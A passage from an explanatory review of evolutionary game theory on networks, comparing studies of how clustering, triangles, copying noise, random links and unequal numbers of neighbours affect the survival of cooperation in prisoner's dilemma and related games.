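|---|---|---|
| New random partners every period | 1.09 | 1.5% |
| Four neighbours on a lattice | 2.56 | 99.7% |
| Four fixed random partners | 2.58 | 99.5% |
| Fixed random partners, unequal numbers | 2.48 | 94.2% |
| The same, with 10% replaced each period | 2.39 | 84.4% |
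| The same, with 30% replaced | 2.10 | 40.2% |
| The same, with 50% replaced | 1.26 | 6.1% |

Fixed random partners sustained cooperation as well as lattice neighbours did, and cooperation broke down as players met more strangers. Cohen and colleagues therefore attribute cooperation to what they call context preservation, in which players keep meeting the same partners while strategies change. A successful cooperator soon meets players who have copied it, and both gain, whereas a successful defector meets its own imitators and its score falls. If partners change every period, the defector can keep finding new cooperators to exploit.

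Ifti, Killingback and Doebeli (2004) reached the opposite conclusion in *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on the spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*. In their game, players choose how much to invest in each other instead of cooperating or defecting. An investment of I costs the player 0.7I and gives the partner 8(1 − e^−I), so each extra unit of investment adds less benefit than the last. Two partners would do best if both invested about 2.4, but in a well-mixed population investment falls to zero. Players add up their payoffs and copy the investment of their most successful neighbour, with occasional small mutations.

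On a lattice of 70 × 70 players, Ifti and colleagues widened the neighbourhood step by step:

| Neighbours per player | Average investment |
|---|---|
| 8 | about 1.05 |
| 24 | nearly the same |
| 48 | about 0.85 |
| 80 | about 0.6 |
| 120 | about 0.04 |

Cooperation also depended on players copying roughly the same neighbours they played with. It disappeared when the radius for copying and the radius for playing differed by more than about half a step.

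Ifti and colleagues then compared a random network with hardly any triangles to one that imitated a network of acquaintances, using 6,000 players in the main runs. At each step in the acquaintance network, a player introduced two of its acquaintances to each other, which closed a triangle, and occasionally a newcomer replaced an existing player. Investment vanished on the random network once players averaged about 20 neighbours, but survived on the acquaintance network until they averaged about 150. Ifti and colleagues call this a very strong argument that clustering is the key to cooperation.

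This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of clustering, because some players in the acquaintance network have far more neighbours than others, and unequal numbers of neighbours can favour cooperation by themselves when players add up their payoffs. The lattice results avoid this problem because every player has the same number of neighbours. With 80 neighbours each, the lattice has a clustering coefficient of about 0.55 and still supports an investment of 0.6, whereas on the random network 20 neighbours are already too many. The lattice also has longer paths and more loops of four, so clustering may not be the only cause of the gap, but unequal numbers of neighbours can't explain it.

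### Why the two studies disagreed

Roca and colleagues trace the disagreement to the choice of lattice. Cohen and colleagues gave each player four lattice neighbours, which makes the clustering coefficient exactly 0. Their random network of 256 players would have had a coefficient of about 0.01 by chance. Because both networks had few or no triangles, the experiment couldn't reveal an effect of clustering. Ifti and colleagues used lattices with eight or more neighbours, which contain many triangles.

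Cohen and colleagues believed that their lattice was clustered. As an illustration, they note that a player shares two neighbours with the player one step north and one step east. But these two diagonal players are not neighbours of each other, so they and their shared neighbours form a square with no triangles. The experiment therefore compared a network full of squares with a network that had few.

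The repeated game may explain why the squares made no difference, even though they can carry a border forward. Suppose the cooperators play Tit-for-Tat and the defectors always defect. Over four moves, two Tit-for-Tat players average 3 points per move and two defectors average 1. When a Tit-for-Tat player meets a defector, it cooperates on the first move and defects from then on, so it averages 0.75 and the defector averages 2.

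On the triangle-free network, a player who has just adopted Tit-for-Tat, with one Tit-for-Tat neighbour and three defecting ones, averages (3 + 3 × 0.75)/4, or 1.31. The next defector out also has one Tit-for-Tat neighbour and three defecting ones, but averages only (2 + 3)/4, or 1.25. It therefore switches to Tit-for-Tat, and so does the defector after that. The spread of cooperation, which stalled after one step in the one-move game, now continues without loops of any kind.

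The game between these two strategies has S = −0.125 and T = 0.5, which makes it a stag hunt. The calculation leaves out copying errors and the simulation's other strategies, but it suggests that cooperation could spread on either network without help from loops. The result for stable partners therefore holds for this repeated game, but it can't be extended to players without memory in a one-move prisoner's dilemma.

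Cohen and colleagues did not claim that clustering never helps, and they mention small positive effects in their other experiments. They were more interested in the growth of long-distance communication, which may make social networks less clustered. They suggest that cooperation could survive this change if people keep the same contacts. *Beyond Geography*, by Axelrod, Riolo and Cohen, returns to this question. Ifti and colleagues worry instead that globalisation may undermine cooperation by giving everyone more links. Both could be right, because the number of triangles in a network and the number of links can change independently.

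### Changing the triangles and keeping the degrees

A better test changes a network's clustering without changing anyone's number of neighbours. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman ran such a test in *The topological issues of cooperation* (2011), published in a journal in 2012 as *Relationship between clustering coefficient and the success of cooperation in networks*. They started from rings and lattices with four, six or eight neighbours per player. They then repeatedly cut two links and reconnected the four players differently, favouring swaps that raised the clustering, until it reached the value they wanted.

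Their players imitated the best neighbour, as in the border calculation, but a cooperator who met a defector lost something: S was 1 − T. With these payoffs, only the difference in cooperating neighbours matters. If every player has k neighbours, a cooperator with n cooperating neighbours earns more than a defector with m of them when

$$T < \frac{k}{k-(n-m)}.$$

With eight neighbours, a cooperator therefore needs one more cooperating neighbour than the defector has if T is below 8/7, and two more if T is between 8/7 and 4/3. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman found that cooperators survived only in the two lowest such ranges, so they studied one value of T from each.

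When half the players started as cooperators, the original ring or lattice always ended with more cooperators than a completely random network. Between these extremes, cooperation did not rise steadily with clustering. On every network derived from a ring, it dropped abruptly after a few swaps and was higher again at some lower level of clustering.

The drop makes sense on a ring, where a block of cooperators can grow only at its two ends. A single long link can stop growth at one end by giving the border defector an extra cooperator to exploit, as on the rewired ring with eight neighbours. With more swaps, blocks can expand in other directions.

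Abramson and Kuperman had found a similar fall and recovery at degree 4. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman saw it when all nodes had the same degree and players did not change strategy at random, although they used a different value of S.

The clustering coefficient alone did not determine the level of cooperation, even with degrees held fixed. Networks derived from a lattice kept more cooperators than networks derived from a ring with the same clustering, number of neighbours and temptation. Cooperators also did much better on the square lattice than on a random network, although both have degree 4 and a clustering coefficient of about 0. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman suggest that the lattice's longer paths or its short loops could be responsible.

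*Evolutionary game on networks with high clustering coefficient* (Morita, 2015) provides further evidence for the role of loops. It derives formulas for the effect of clustering in the snowdrift game. The degree-4 lattice behaved as the formulas predict for a clustering coefficient of about 0.5, but the degree-8 lattice behaved as if its coefficient were 0.7 instead of 0.43. Morita attributes the excess to loops of four or more players.

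Morita also argues that clustering has no influence in the prisoner's dilemma when payoffs only weakly affect copying, because one strategy then always takes over, leaving no stable mixture of strategies for clustering to shift. Clustering could still change the level of temptation at which defectors take over.

### When cooperators are rare at the start

When Kuperman and Risau-Gusman repeated their experiment with only 10% cooperators at the start, the advantage of clustering was reversed. Cooperators now often died out, and they did so more often on the rings and lattices than on random networks. In the runs where they survived, their final share depended on clustering much as before. The researchers also tried a rule under which players choose among better-scoring neighbours at random, with probability proportional to payoff. Average cooperation was again higher on ordered networks with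 a 50% start, at least when the temptation to defect was low, and higher on random networks with a 10% start.

The reason lies in the smallest group that can grow. On a lattice with eight neighbours, three cooperators on their own always disappear, because some defector touches two or three of them and earns more than any of them does. Four cooperators in a square can expand, at least when T is below 8/7. If each player starts as a cooperator with probability p, the chance that a lattice of N players contains at least one such square is roughly

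$$1-(1-p^4)^N.$$

With 1,000 players, this is almost certain when half of them cooperate, but has only about a 10% chance of happening when one in ten does. The real chance of success is lower, because another cooperator nearby can raise a defector's payoff enough to destroy the square.

On a random network, three cooperators can be enough for cooperation to start spreading. If one of them is linked to the other two and no defector touches more than one of the three, the cooperator in the middle earns more than the defectors around it. Those defectors copy it, and the group becomes a star, with a central cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate. The star then stops growing, as on the tree, because each player at its tips has only one cooperating neighbour.

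The star starts growing again if two of its tips happen to be linked, forming a triangle with the centre. Each of those tips then has two cooperating neighbours, while the defectors beyond it have only one. By Kuperman and Risau-Gusman's approximation, the chance of such a link is about 22% in a network of 1,000 players with eight neighbours each. A link between two separate stars has the same effect without forming a triangle.

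Clustering makes it harder for a few scattered cooperators to get started, but it helps an established group spread. Many studies always start with half the players cooperating, so their results mainly show the advantage of clustering.

### Blocks and stars at high temptation

Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, compared a lattice and a random network in which all 10,000 players had eight neighbours. The game was the same as in the border calculation, with S = P = 0 and imitation of the best, and half the players started as cooperators. Segovia-Martin ran 1,000 simulations of about 100 rounds for each network at each value of temptation, and classified every surviving group of cooperators by shape.

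On the lattice, cooperation stayed high until T was about 1.55, then fell to 43% at T = 1.60, 21% at 1.65 and 0.02% at 1.67. On the random network, cooperation began to fall at a much lower T. It dropped from about 92% at T = 1.10 to 64% at 1.15 and 19% at 1.45, and was about 0.1% from 1.55 onwards.

The threshold on the lattice comes from another border calculation. In a three-by-three block of cooperators, the one in the middle earns 8 and those halfway along a side earn 5. The best-placed defector touches three cooperators and earns 3T. The block grows if 3T is less than 5, so T must be below 5/3, or about 1.67. Between 5/3 and 8/3 the block doesn't grow, but it doesn't shrink either, because the cooperators at its edge are all neighbours of the one who earns 8. On the random network, almost all the groups that survived at high temptation were stars, or pairs of stars with their centres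 linked. Their centres also earn 8, but the stars can't grow.

Cooperation can still reach high levels in random networks when T is close to 1, because so many players cooperate at the start that a new cooperator often has a second cooperating neighbour by chance. As T rises, these scattered cooperators help the defectors who exploit them more than they help other cooperators.

Above a temptation of 5/3, neither network supports much cooperation, though the random network keeps slightly more. Blocks and stars are both safe at these temptations, provided no other cooperator raises the payoffs of the defectors around them. The remaining level of cooperation depends mainly on how often a block or star forms in the first few rounds.

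The lattice figures just below 5/3 are probably too low, because many blocks were still growing when the simulations ended. Longer runs would then widen the lattice's lead. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of triangles, because the lattice also has longer paths and more loops of four.

### Triangles among unequal players

*Sustainability, behavior patterns and crises* (2025) also names clustering as the network property that determines whether cooperative behaviour spreads, but for a different reason. In its model, reciprocators punish selfish players, and at least two neighbouring reciprocators must act together to do so. The two punishers and their target form a triangle, so punishment requires triangles in the network. The rewiring in this model keeps only the average number of neighbours fixed, so individual players can gain or lose links as the clustering changes.

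Assenza, Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora (2008), in *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks*, controlled for this in networks where a few players have very many neighbours and most have few. Their 5,000-player networks had the same degree distribution but clustering coefficients from 0 to 0.65. Players accumulated payoffs and followed the replicator rule, with S = P = 0.

On the most clustered networks, nearly everyone cooperated up to T = 2, whereas without clustering cooperation declined steadily as T rose. Assenza and colleagues attribute the difference to players with few neighbours, who are often linked both to a very well-connected player and to each other. They earn something from one another, so they don't depend entirely on the well-connected player and are slower to follow if it defects. Rong, Yang and Wang (2010) found in *Feedback reciprocity mechanism promotes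 the cooperation of highly clustered scale-free networks* that triangles also support cooperation in public goods games on networks of this kind.

At higher temptations the advantage disappeared. Between T = 2 and T = 2.5, cooperation dropped from nearly complete to zero on the most clustered networks, but fell toward zero more slowly on networks with little clustering. On networks without clustering, defectors take over the less connected players first, while the best-connected cooperators keep cooperating longer. Assenza and colleagues found that on the clustered networks, defectors spread among players of every degree at once.

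## Random links when copying is noisy

In most of the experiments on triangles, players never copied a neighbour who had earned less than they had. Physicists studying the same games usually allowed this by using the Fermi rule, which compares a player with one random neighbour at a time. Under this rule, random links often help cooperators, and triangles help only if they connect to each other in the right way.

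### Temptation against noise

The noise, K, sets how large a difference in payoff has to be before players reliably respond to it. A player whose neighbour has earned 0.5 less copies that neighbour 0.7% of the time when K = 0.1, 22% when K = 0.4 and 40% when K = 1.2.

Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki measured how much temptation cooperators can withstand at each level of noise in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (2005). They held S and P at 0, fixed K, and raised T until the cooperators died out. Repeating this for many values of K gave them a curve, which they plotted as a phase diagram. Below the curve cooperators and defectors coexist indefinitely, and above it only defectors remain. Players revised their strategies one at a time, in populations of up to four million.

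On the square lattice with four neighbours, cooperators withstand the most temptation when K is about 0.32. As K goes to zero or to infinity, the threshold falls to T = 1, the same as in a well-mixed population. *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that at T = 1.03, cooperators survive only when K is between 0.084 and 1.15, so they need some mistakes in copying.

The hump is also low. At K = 0.4, cooperators die out once T passes 1.073, whereas when players copied their best-scoring neighbour, cooperators did well on an eight-neighbour lattice up to about T = 1.55. Random choices make the borders between cooperators and defectors ragged, so a defector there can exploit more cooperators at once.

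### Two ways of dying out

Hauert and Szabó compared three networks in which everyone has four neighbours: a square lattice, the same lattice with 3% of its links replaced by random ones, and a random regular graph. They set K to 0.1 and varied r, the ratio of cost to net benefit. Cooperators did best on the random regular graph and worst on the lattice, with the lightly rewired network in between. They call this surprising, since random links break up clusters of cooperators and would be expected to hurt them. The original lattice has no triangles, though, so rewiring it could not destroy any. Their "small world" has short paths but not the high clustering of a rewired ring.

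Even so, the conditions are harsh. On the lattice, cooperators die out at r = 0.0211, so the benefit has to be about 48 times the cost. (Hauert and Szabó's summary speaks of a factor of 20, which is too low for this threshold.)

The networks also differ in how cooperators disappear as r approaches the threshold. On the lattice, the last cooperators live in scattered colonies that drift, split, merge and sometimes vanish. An infection that passes only between neighbours behaves in the same way: it lasts as long as new outbreaks keep pace with recoveries. Physicists call this kind of transition directed percolation. Near the threshold, the share of cooperators ρ follows a power law:

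$$\rho \propto (r_c - r)^{0.57}.$$

Halving the distance between r and the threshold therefore removes only about a third of the cooperators. They remain fairly common until r is very close to the threshold, and then their numbers drop steeply.

On the other two networks the decline is linear, so halving the distance halves the number of cooperators. This is a mean-field-type transition, named after the approximation that replaces each player's neighbours with the population average. Long links carry strategies between distant colonies, so what happens in one place no longer depends mainly on what happens nearby. Even so, cooperators on these networks don't vanish as soon as r is above zero, as they would in a well-mixed population.

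Near a threshold of either kind, chance can wipe out the last few colonies in a small simulated population. Hauert and Szabó used between 160,000 and a million players to avoid this, while many of the small-world experiments used 1,000.

### When players can refuse to play

Several of these studies added a third strategy, the loner, who refuses to play. A loner and anyone paired with it each receive a small fixed payoff, usually 0.3. Loners earn more than defectors who meet each other but less than cooperators who meet each other, and defectors exploit cooperators. Each strategy can therefore invade one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. In Szabó and Hauert, *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation* (2002), a well-mixed population always ended with only loners.

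On the square lattice all three strategies coexist, and cooperators survive even at values of r far above the 0.021 at which they would otherwise die out. Each neighbourhood passes through the cycle at its own time, so the overall shares stay steady. Random links synchronise the neighbourhoods, and the whole population starts to oscillate. Hauert and Szabó found these thresholds:

| Value of r | Square lattice | 3% random links | Random regular graph |
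|---|---|---|---|
| Loners die out below | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| Whole population oscillates above | never | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| One strategy takes over above | never | none reported | 0.26 |

Szabó and Vukov (2004), in *Cooperation for volunteering and partially random partnerships*, asked whether it matters if random partners are permanent. They used T = 1.5, S = −0.1 and K = 0.1. In one version they replaced a share of the lattice's links with fixed random ones. The population began to oscillate when that share reached 2%, but all three strategies survived even when every link was random. In the other version, players kept their lattice neighbours but sometimes met a random stranger instead. Oscillations then began at 1.1%, and above about 9% the loners took over. (The paper also gives 2.1% as the upper limit for oscillations, but its own runs at 3% still oscillate.)

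Temporary partners do more damage because a defector loses nothing when the player who copies it is only a temporary partner, as Cohen and colleagues argued for repeated games. Random links help cooperators in the plain dilemma at K = 0.1, but when players could opt out, both kinds of randomness lowered cooperators' earnings, raised defectors' earnings and reduced the average payoff.

In *Spatial prisoner's dilemma game with volunteering in Newman-Watts small-world networks* (2005), Wu, Xu and colleagues added random links to a 200 × 200 lattice instead of replacing existing ones. They also changed the copying rule so that players averaged their payoffs, copied neighbours in proportion to those averages, and sometimes switched at random when everyone around them had the same strategy and payoff. At a very low temptation, T = 1.02, the fewest players opted out as loners when each original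 link had about a 10% chance of adding a random one. With many more random links, the population oscillated strongly. Wu and colleagues credit the low number of loners partly to the network's small-world structure, with its short paths and high clustering. But clustering does not explain the result, because they too started from a lattice without triangles, and adding random links to so large a network creates hardly any.

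### Triangles have to connect

The reason cooperation without loners fails on the square lattice when players make almost no mistakes is easiest to see on a random regular graph, where the links are tree-like. In *Cooperation in noisy case* (2006), Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki studied such a graph with four neighbours per player. As on the square lattice, the threshold for cooperation rose and then fell as the noise K increased. Its peak, at K of about 0.37, was higher than on the lattice, but the threshold again fell to T = 1 as the noise vanished.

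On such a graph, a defector who copies a cooperator earns only 1, less than the T earned by each defector beyond it, so cooperation spreads only one step. Under imitation of the best, this new cooperator kept cooperating. Under the Fermi rule, it compares itself with only one neighbour, which is a defector three times out of four. When that happens and there is almost no noise, it goes back to defecting.

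Defection spreads more easily. A player who has just copied a lone defector still has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T. Those neighbours earn 3 each, so they copy that player whenever T is above 1. Without noise, defectors can therefore extend a branch once T exceeds 1, but cooperators cannot.

Copying mistakes help cooperators get past this obstacle. At T = 1.05, a defector who compares itself with the newcomer copies it 0.7% of the time when K = 0.01, but 47% of the time when K = 0.37. The newcomer then has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2, which is more than its remaining defecting neighbours earn, so they tend to copy it too. With far more noise, players in the middle of a successful group copy defectors almost as readily as they copy each other, and the group loses its advantage. Cooperation therefore does best at an intermediate level of noise.

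Triangles offer a way past the same obstacle without mistakes. Szabó and colleagues tested this on the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that touch at their corners. Each player belongs to two triangles, and the two have only that player in common. Suppose the three players in one triangle cooperate and everyone else defects:

1. Each cooperator earns 2. A defector next to them earns T, so it is likely to copy one of them.
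2. This newcomer earns only 1 and may soon switch back. But the cooperator it copied now earns 3.
3. The third player in their triangle is a defector linked to both of them, and earns 2T. If T is below 3/2, it is likely to copy the cooperator who earns 3.
4. If it does so before the newcomer gives up, all three players in the new triangle cooperate, each earns at least 2, and the process can repeat in the next triangle.

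The same condition, 2T < 3, let the border advance on the ring under imitation of the best. In the simulations, the threshold on the kagome lattice did approach 3/2 as the noise approached zero, and it fell steadily as the noise increased.

However, many triangles are not enough. Szabó and colleagues also built a lattice from groups of four players, all linked to each other, with one link from each player to a neighbouring group. Its clustering coefficient is 1/2, higher than the kagome lattice's, but its phase diagram was almost identical to the square lattice's. Cooperators can fill one group, but they can spread to others only through single links that belong to no triangle. In the table below, every player has four neighbours, and the last column gives the highest temptation at which cooperators survive as noise goes to zero.

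| Network | Clustering coefficient | Connected triangles throughout? | Limit on T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 0 | No | 1 |
| Random regular graph | about 0 | No | 1 |
| Lattice of four-player groups | 1/2 | No | 1 |
| Kagome lattice | 1/3 | Yes | 3/2 |
| Randomly connected triangles | 1/3 | Yes | about 3/2 |
| Ring | 1/2 | Yes | 1 |

Vukov and colleagues built the network of randomly connected triangles from triangles like those of the kagome lattice. At low noise this network, which is both clustered and random, supported more cooperation than any other they compared. Branches of cooperators stop growing where they meet, because a defector caught between two branches can exploit both. Branches meet often on a lattice, because they soon loop back towards each other, and less often when the connections are random.

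Once K exceeds about 0.4, cooperators do best on the ordinary random regular graph, which has no triangles. This may be why Pereira and colleagues, who used the Fermi rule with K = 1, found that rewiring a ring helped cooperators. Longer loops also have the opposite effect under the Fermi rule. The square lattice's loops of four hinder cooperators, whereas under imitation of the best they helped cooperators advance along a straight border.

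### Does the rule about triangles hold?

Szabó and colleagues conjectured that, as noise approaches zero, cooperation survives only where triangles that share players span the whole network. The conjecture applies to the Fermi rule; other kinds of noise-free copying can sustain cooperation on the square lattice. Their early results from other networks mostly agreed with it. Cooperation survived on the triangular lattice and on the square lattice with eight neighbours, and died out on the honeycomb and cubic lattices, which have no triangles. *Pink-noise dynamics in an evolutionary game on a regular graph* (2023) extends the comparison to random regular graphs with 3 to 24 neighbours per player. It reports that there too, low noise tends to eliminate cooperators and higher noise tends to preserve them.

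One of the supporting cases looks wrong. Szabó and colleagues list the body-centred cubic lattice, with eight neighbours per player, among the networks that triangles span. But that lattice contains no triangles, because every link joins a cube's corner to its centre. If they simulated the lattice they named, it is a counterexample, and some feature other than triangles can have the same effect.

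The rule also depends on playing in pairs. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, varied the group size. On the square lattice, cooperators in two-player games survived most easily at an intermediate level of noise. When each player and its four neighbours formed a group of five, cooperators survived most easily when noise was lowest. The same change occurred on the honeycomb lattice and on a random regular graph. They explain that members of a group affect each other's payoffs even when no link joins them, so playing in groups has much the same effect as adding triangles. On the triangular lattice, which already has triangles, larger groups did not change the pattern.

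The ring is an exception that Szabó and colleagues recognised from the start. It matters because so many small-world networks begin as rings. *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Newman-Watts networks* (Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki, 2007) examined a ring with four neighbours per player. Triangles run all the way round it, yet the threshold falls to T = 1 as the noise vanishes. Under imitation of the best, the cooperator at the border kept cooperating because it had a more successful cooperator to copy. Under the Fermi rule, it may happen to pick the defector next to it instead, and then it switches. The players also form a line, so a group of cooperators cannot get round an obstacle.

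At moderate noise, the ring behaves unlike any of the lattices. With T = 1.03, everyone defects until K reaches 0.079. As K rises further, the two strategies coexist, then everyone cooperates, and finally everyone defects again. When K is above about 0.15, the strategies never coexist, and the population switches from full cooperation to full defection as T passes a threshold.

Vukov and colleagues then added random links, allowing no player more than five neighbours and scaling payoffs so that an extra neighbour brought no automatic advantage. The abrupt flip disappeared and the range of coexistence widened. Once the added links exceeded about 4% of the original number, cooperators could survive some temptation to defect even as noise approached zero. At that point, only about one player in six has an extra link. The 4% estimate is uncertain by two percentage points either way, because populations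 take extremely long to settle at such low noise.

### An intermediate amount of randomness

These results help explain a finding that supports the idea that small worlds are the best networks for cooperation. In *Randomness enhances cooperation* (2007), Ren, Wang and Qi placed 1,000 players on a ring with six neighbours each. They swapped the ends of randomly chosen pairs of links, which made the network more random without changing how many neighbours anyone had. All players revised their strategies at the same time, with K = 0.08 in the main runs, and each result is an average of 100 runs.

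When the temptation T was below 1.04, cooperators were most common on the unaltered ring and declined as more links were swapped at random. Above 1.04, they nearly died out on both the ring and the fully random network, but survived when about 20% of the links had been swapped. At T = 1.08, cooperation was highest when both the noise and the share of swapped links were moderate, a region Ren and colleagues call an "optimal island". More noise narrowed the range of T in which swapping links helped cooperation.

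Ren and colleagues argue that the best network combines clusters that protect cooperators with short paths that help them spread. They explain the failure of the fully random network by treating it as a well-mixed population. That can't be the whole reason, since Hauert and Szabó found that cooperators survive on random regular graphs. The phase diagrams suggest another reason. At low noise levels such as K = 0.08, cooperators depend on connected triangles. The fully random network has hardly any, while the ring has plenty but confines cooperators to a line. With 20% of the links swapped, the clustering coefficient is still about 0.31, half its value on the ring, and cooperators have many ways around an obstacle. If so, having more than one route matters more than having short paths.

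These studies did not test that explanation directly. The exact optimum is also uncertain because, with only 1,000 players, some of the extinctions on either side of it could be due to chance. The result disappears when the temptation to defect is low, so it does not show that small worlds are best in general.

The peak also disappears when players have different numbers of neighbours. Ren and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary Watts–Strogatz rewiring. Cooperation rose until about 20% of the links had been rewired, then stayed level all the way to a random network. That level was higher than the peak on networks where every player had the same number of neighbours.

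In *Random topologies and the emergence of cooperation*, Vilone, Sánchez and Gómez-Gardeñes (2010) went beyond the random network by adding links to a ring until every player was linked to every other. They used imitation of the best and the replicator rule. Most runs had 1,000 players, half of them cooperating at the start.

On a ring where each player had two neighbours, only about 14% of players ended up cooperating under imitation of the best, whatever the temptation to defect (T). A defector next to a cooperator always earns more than that cooperator, so defectors on the ring never switch, and cooperators last only in unbroken blocks of at least three. A shortcut can make defectors switch by linking one to a cooperator in the middle of a distant block. Cooperation rose sharply once players had about two added links each. It stayed high until they had about 200 each at T = 1.05, and about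 20 each at T = 1.25. It disappeared as the network came close to linking every player to every other.

When each player on the ring started with four neighbours, about 96% cooperated at T = 1.05. Adding a few random links lowered that share, but it recovered when the added links outnumbered the original ones. Abramson and Kuperman had earlier seen a similar fall and recovery on rewired rings of the same degree.

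Vilone and colleagues conclude that shortcuts can promote cooperation without clustering, since cooperation was highest in networks with very few triangles. They found the same pattern with both rules and with mixtures of the two, but they left out rules that allow mistakes, so the result cannot be assumed to hold for the Fermi rule. The result also does not isolate the effect of shortcuts, because each added link raises the average number of neighbours, and adding links at random gives some players many more neighbours than others. Vilone and colleagues themselves attribute the high cooperation to well-connected cooperators, whose strategy spreads to the many players around them.

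## Unequal numbers of neighbours as a hidden variable

Ordinary Watts–Strogatz rewiring breaks triangles and shortens paths, but it also gives some players more neighbours than others. This third change is easy to miss because the average number of neighbours stays the same. It matters whenever players add up their payoffs from all their games, since a player with more neighbours plays more games and can earn more with either strategy. A difference in cooperation between a ring and a rewired ring could therefore come from any of the three changes.

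### How rewiring spreads the degrees

Rewiring moves only the far end of a link. On a ring of degree k, every player therefore keeps the k/2 links that start from it, although they may now lead somewhere else. Each of the k/2 links that arrive from the other side stays with probability 1 − p. On average, pk/2 links that used to end at other players also land on this one. On a large ring, a player's degree is then

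$$k_i = \frac{k}{2} + A + B.$$

A is the number of arriving links that stay, which follows a binomial distribution with k/2 trials and probability 1 − p. B is the number of new arrivals, which follows a Poisson distribution with mean pk/2. The average degree is still k, but the variance is now (k/2)p(2 − p). These are the values for an average of four neighbours:

| Network | Clustering coefficient | Players with exactly 4 neighbours | Players with 6 or more | Standard deviation of degree |
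|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, p = 0 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Rewired, p = 0.1 | 0.36 | 69% | 1% | 0.6 |
| Rewired, p = 0.5 | 0.06 | 32% | 11% | 1.2 |
| Rewired, p = 1 | about 0 | 27% | 14% | 1.4 |
| Erdős–Rényi random graph | about 0 | 20% | 21% | 2.0 |

At p = 0.1, where Abramson and Kuperman found the most defectors, about 30% of players no longer have exactly four neighbours. Even at p = 1, the rewired ring differs slightly from an Erdős–Rényi random graph, because every player on the ring still has at least two neighbours, while about 9% of players on the random graph have one or none. According to *Generalization of the small-world effect* (2019), slight changes to the rewiring procedure can produce results that clearly differ from those expected on random graphs.

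### Swapping links without changing degrees

A different way of adding random links leaves every degree alone:

1. Start with a ring or lattice on which all players have the same number of neighbours.
2. Choose two links at random, say A–B and C–D.
3. Exchange their ends, so that A is now linked to D and C to B.
4. If this would link a player to itself or duplicate an existing link, cancel the exchange and choose another pair.
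5. Repeat until the intended share of links has moved.

Each of the four players in a swap loses one neighbour and gains one. The number of triangles and the path lengths change much as they do under ordinary rewiring, although each swap usually creates two shortcuts. Enough swaps produce a random regular graph.

Santos, Rodrigues and Pacheco (2005), in *Epidemic spreading and cooperation dynamics on homogeneous small-world networks*, used networks in which every node has the same number of neighbours (equal degree) to separate the effect of shortcuts from that of unequal degrees. They found that the two affect cooperation in opposite directions, so one can measure only their combined effect on an ordinary small-world network. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, explain why. Shortcuts prevent cooperators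 from forming compact clusters, which helps defectors when S is negative. Unequal degrees help cooperators, and this effect was larger in the networks they studied.

### From slightly unequal to very unequal

Players in Watts–Strogatz networks differ only mildly in their number of neighbours. Santos and colleagues simulated networks with much larger differences, using 10,000 players with an average of four neighbours. They covered the whole game plane and started each run with half the players cooperating. Players added up their payoffs and updated their strategies by the replicator rule. The researchers gave each population 10,000 rounds to settle, measured it over 1,000 more, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

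On one type of network, nearly all players had close to the average number of neighbours. On the others, the share of players with k neighbours fell in proportion to k⁻³. Networks with this kind of power-law distribution are called scale-free, and their best-connected players are called hubs. Santos and colleagues built them with the Barabási–Albert model, which adds players one at a time. Each new player links to existing players with probability proportional to the number of neighbours they already have, so well-connected players tend to gain more links.

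In a network of 10,000 players built this way, with two links per newcomer, about 140 players should have 20 or more neighbours, and about six should have 100 or more. An Erdős–Rényi graph of the same size and average degree is very unlikely to have even one player with 20 or more.

Early players in the Barabási–Albert model tend to become hubs and to be linked to each other. To remove this pattern, Santos and colleagues also swapped the links of these networks at random, which kept every hub's degree but changed its neighbours. They found:

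| Network | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | The strategies coexist | Cooperators win only if S > T − 1 | Defectors win |
| Slightly unequal degrees | Defectors prevail only at higher T | Cooperators also resist in some games with S < T − 1 | Cooperators survive in some games |
| Scale-free, links swapped | Cooperators dominate at every T | Cooperators survive in more games with S < T − 1 | Cooperators survive in more games |
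| Barabási–Albert | Defectors die out | Cooperators win where the two coexisted after swapping | Cooperators survive at more negative S |

The pattern held for populations from 100 to 100,000, though results from the smallest ones were less clear-cut. It also confirmed an earlier finding by Santos and Pacheco. They reported in 2005 that cooperators dominated on scale-free networks throughout the range of prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift games they tried, as Fu, Liu and Wang (2007) recount in *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on heterogeneous Newman-Watts small-world network*. Removing the original arrangement of links weakened cooperation there too.

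The first two rows of the table don't isolate the effect of unequal degrees, although Santos and colleagues attribute the difference to it. Moving from a well-mixed population to a network also reduces each player's partners from 9,999 to about four, and having a few fixed partners can sustain cooperation by itself. The last three rows are a better comparison because they have the same average degree. The last two also have identical degrees, so the difference between them must come from who is linked to whom.

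### Why a hub favours cooperation

At first, having many neighbours helps either strategy. In a game with S = 0 and T = 1.5, a hub with 20 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, earns 10 if it cooperates and 15 if it defects. Most other players have only a few neighbours and earn much less, so they are likely to copy the hub whether it cooperates or defects.

What happens next depends on the hub's strategy. Suppose the hub cooperates, and one of its defecting neighbours has three other neighbours, who all defect. This neighbour earns 1.5. Under the replicator rule, it compares itself with the hub one time in four and then copies it with probability (10 − 1.5)/30, or 28%, so its chance of switching is about 7% per round. Each neighbour who switches adds 1 to the hub's payoff, so once 19 of the 20 cooperate, the last defector's chance of switching rises to about 15% per round.

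A defecting hub spreads its strategy faster at first. A cooperator whose other three neighbours cooperate earns 3, and has about a 10% chance per round of copying a hub that earns 15. But each neighbour who copies the hub lowers the hub's payoff by 1.5. Once only two of the hub's neighbours still cooperate, the hub earns 3, and a cooperator who also earns 3 no longer copies it. This limit didn't apply to the influential player that Kim and colleagues added to a lattice, because its payoff didn't depend on most of its followers.

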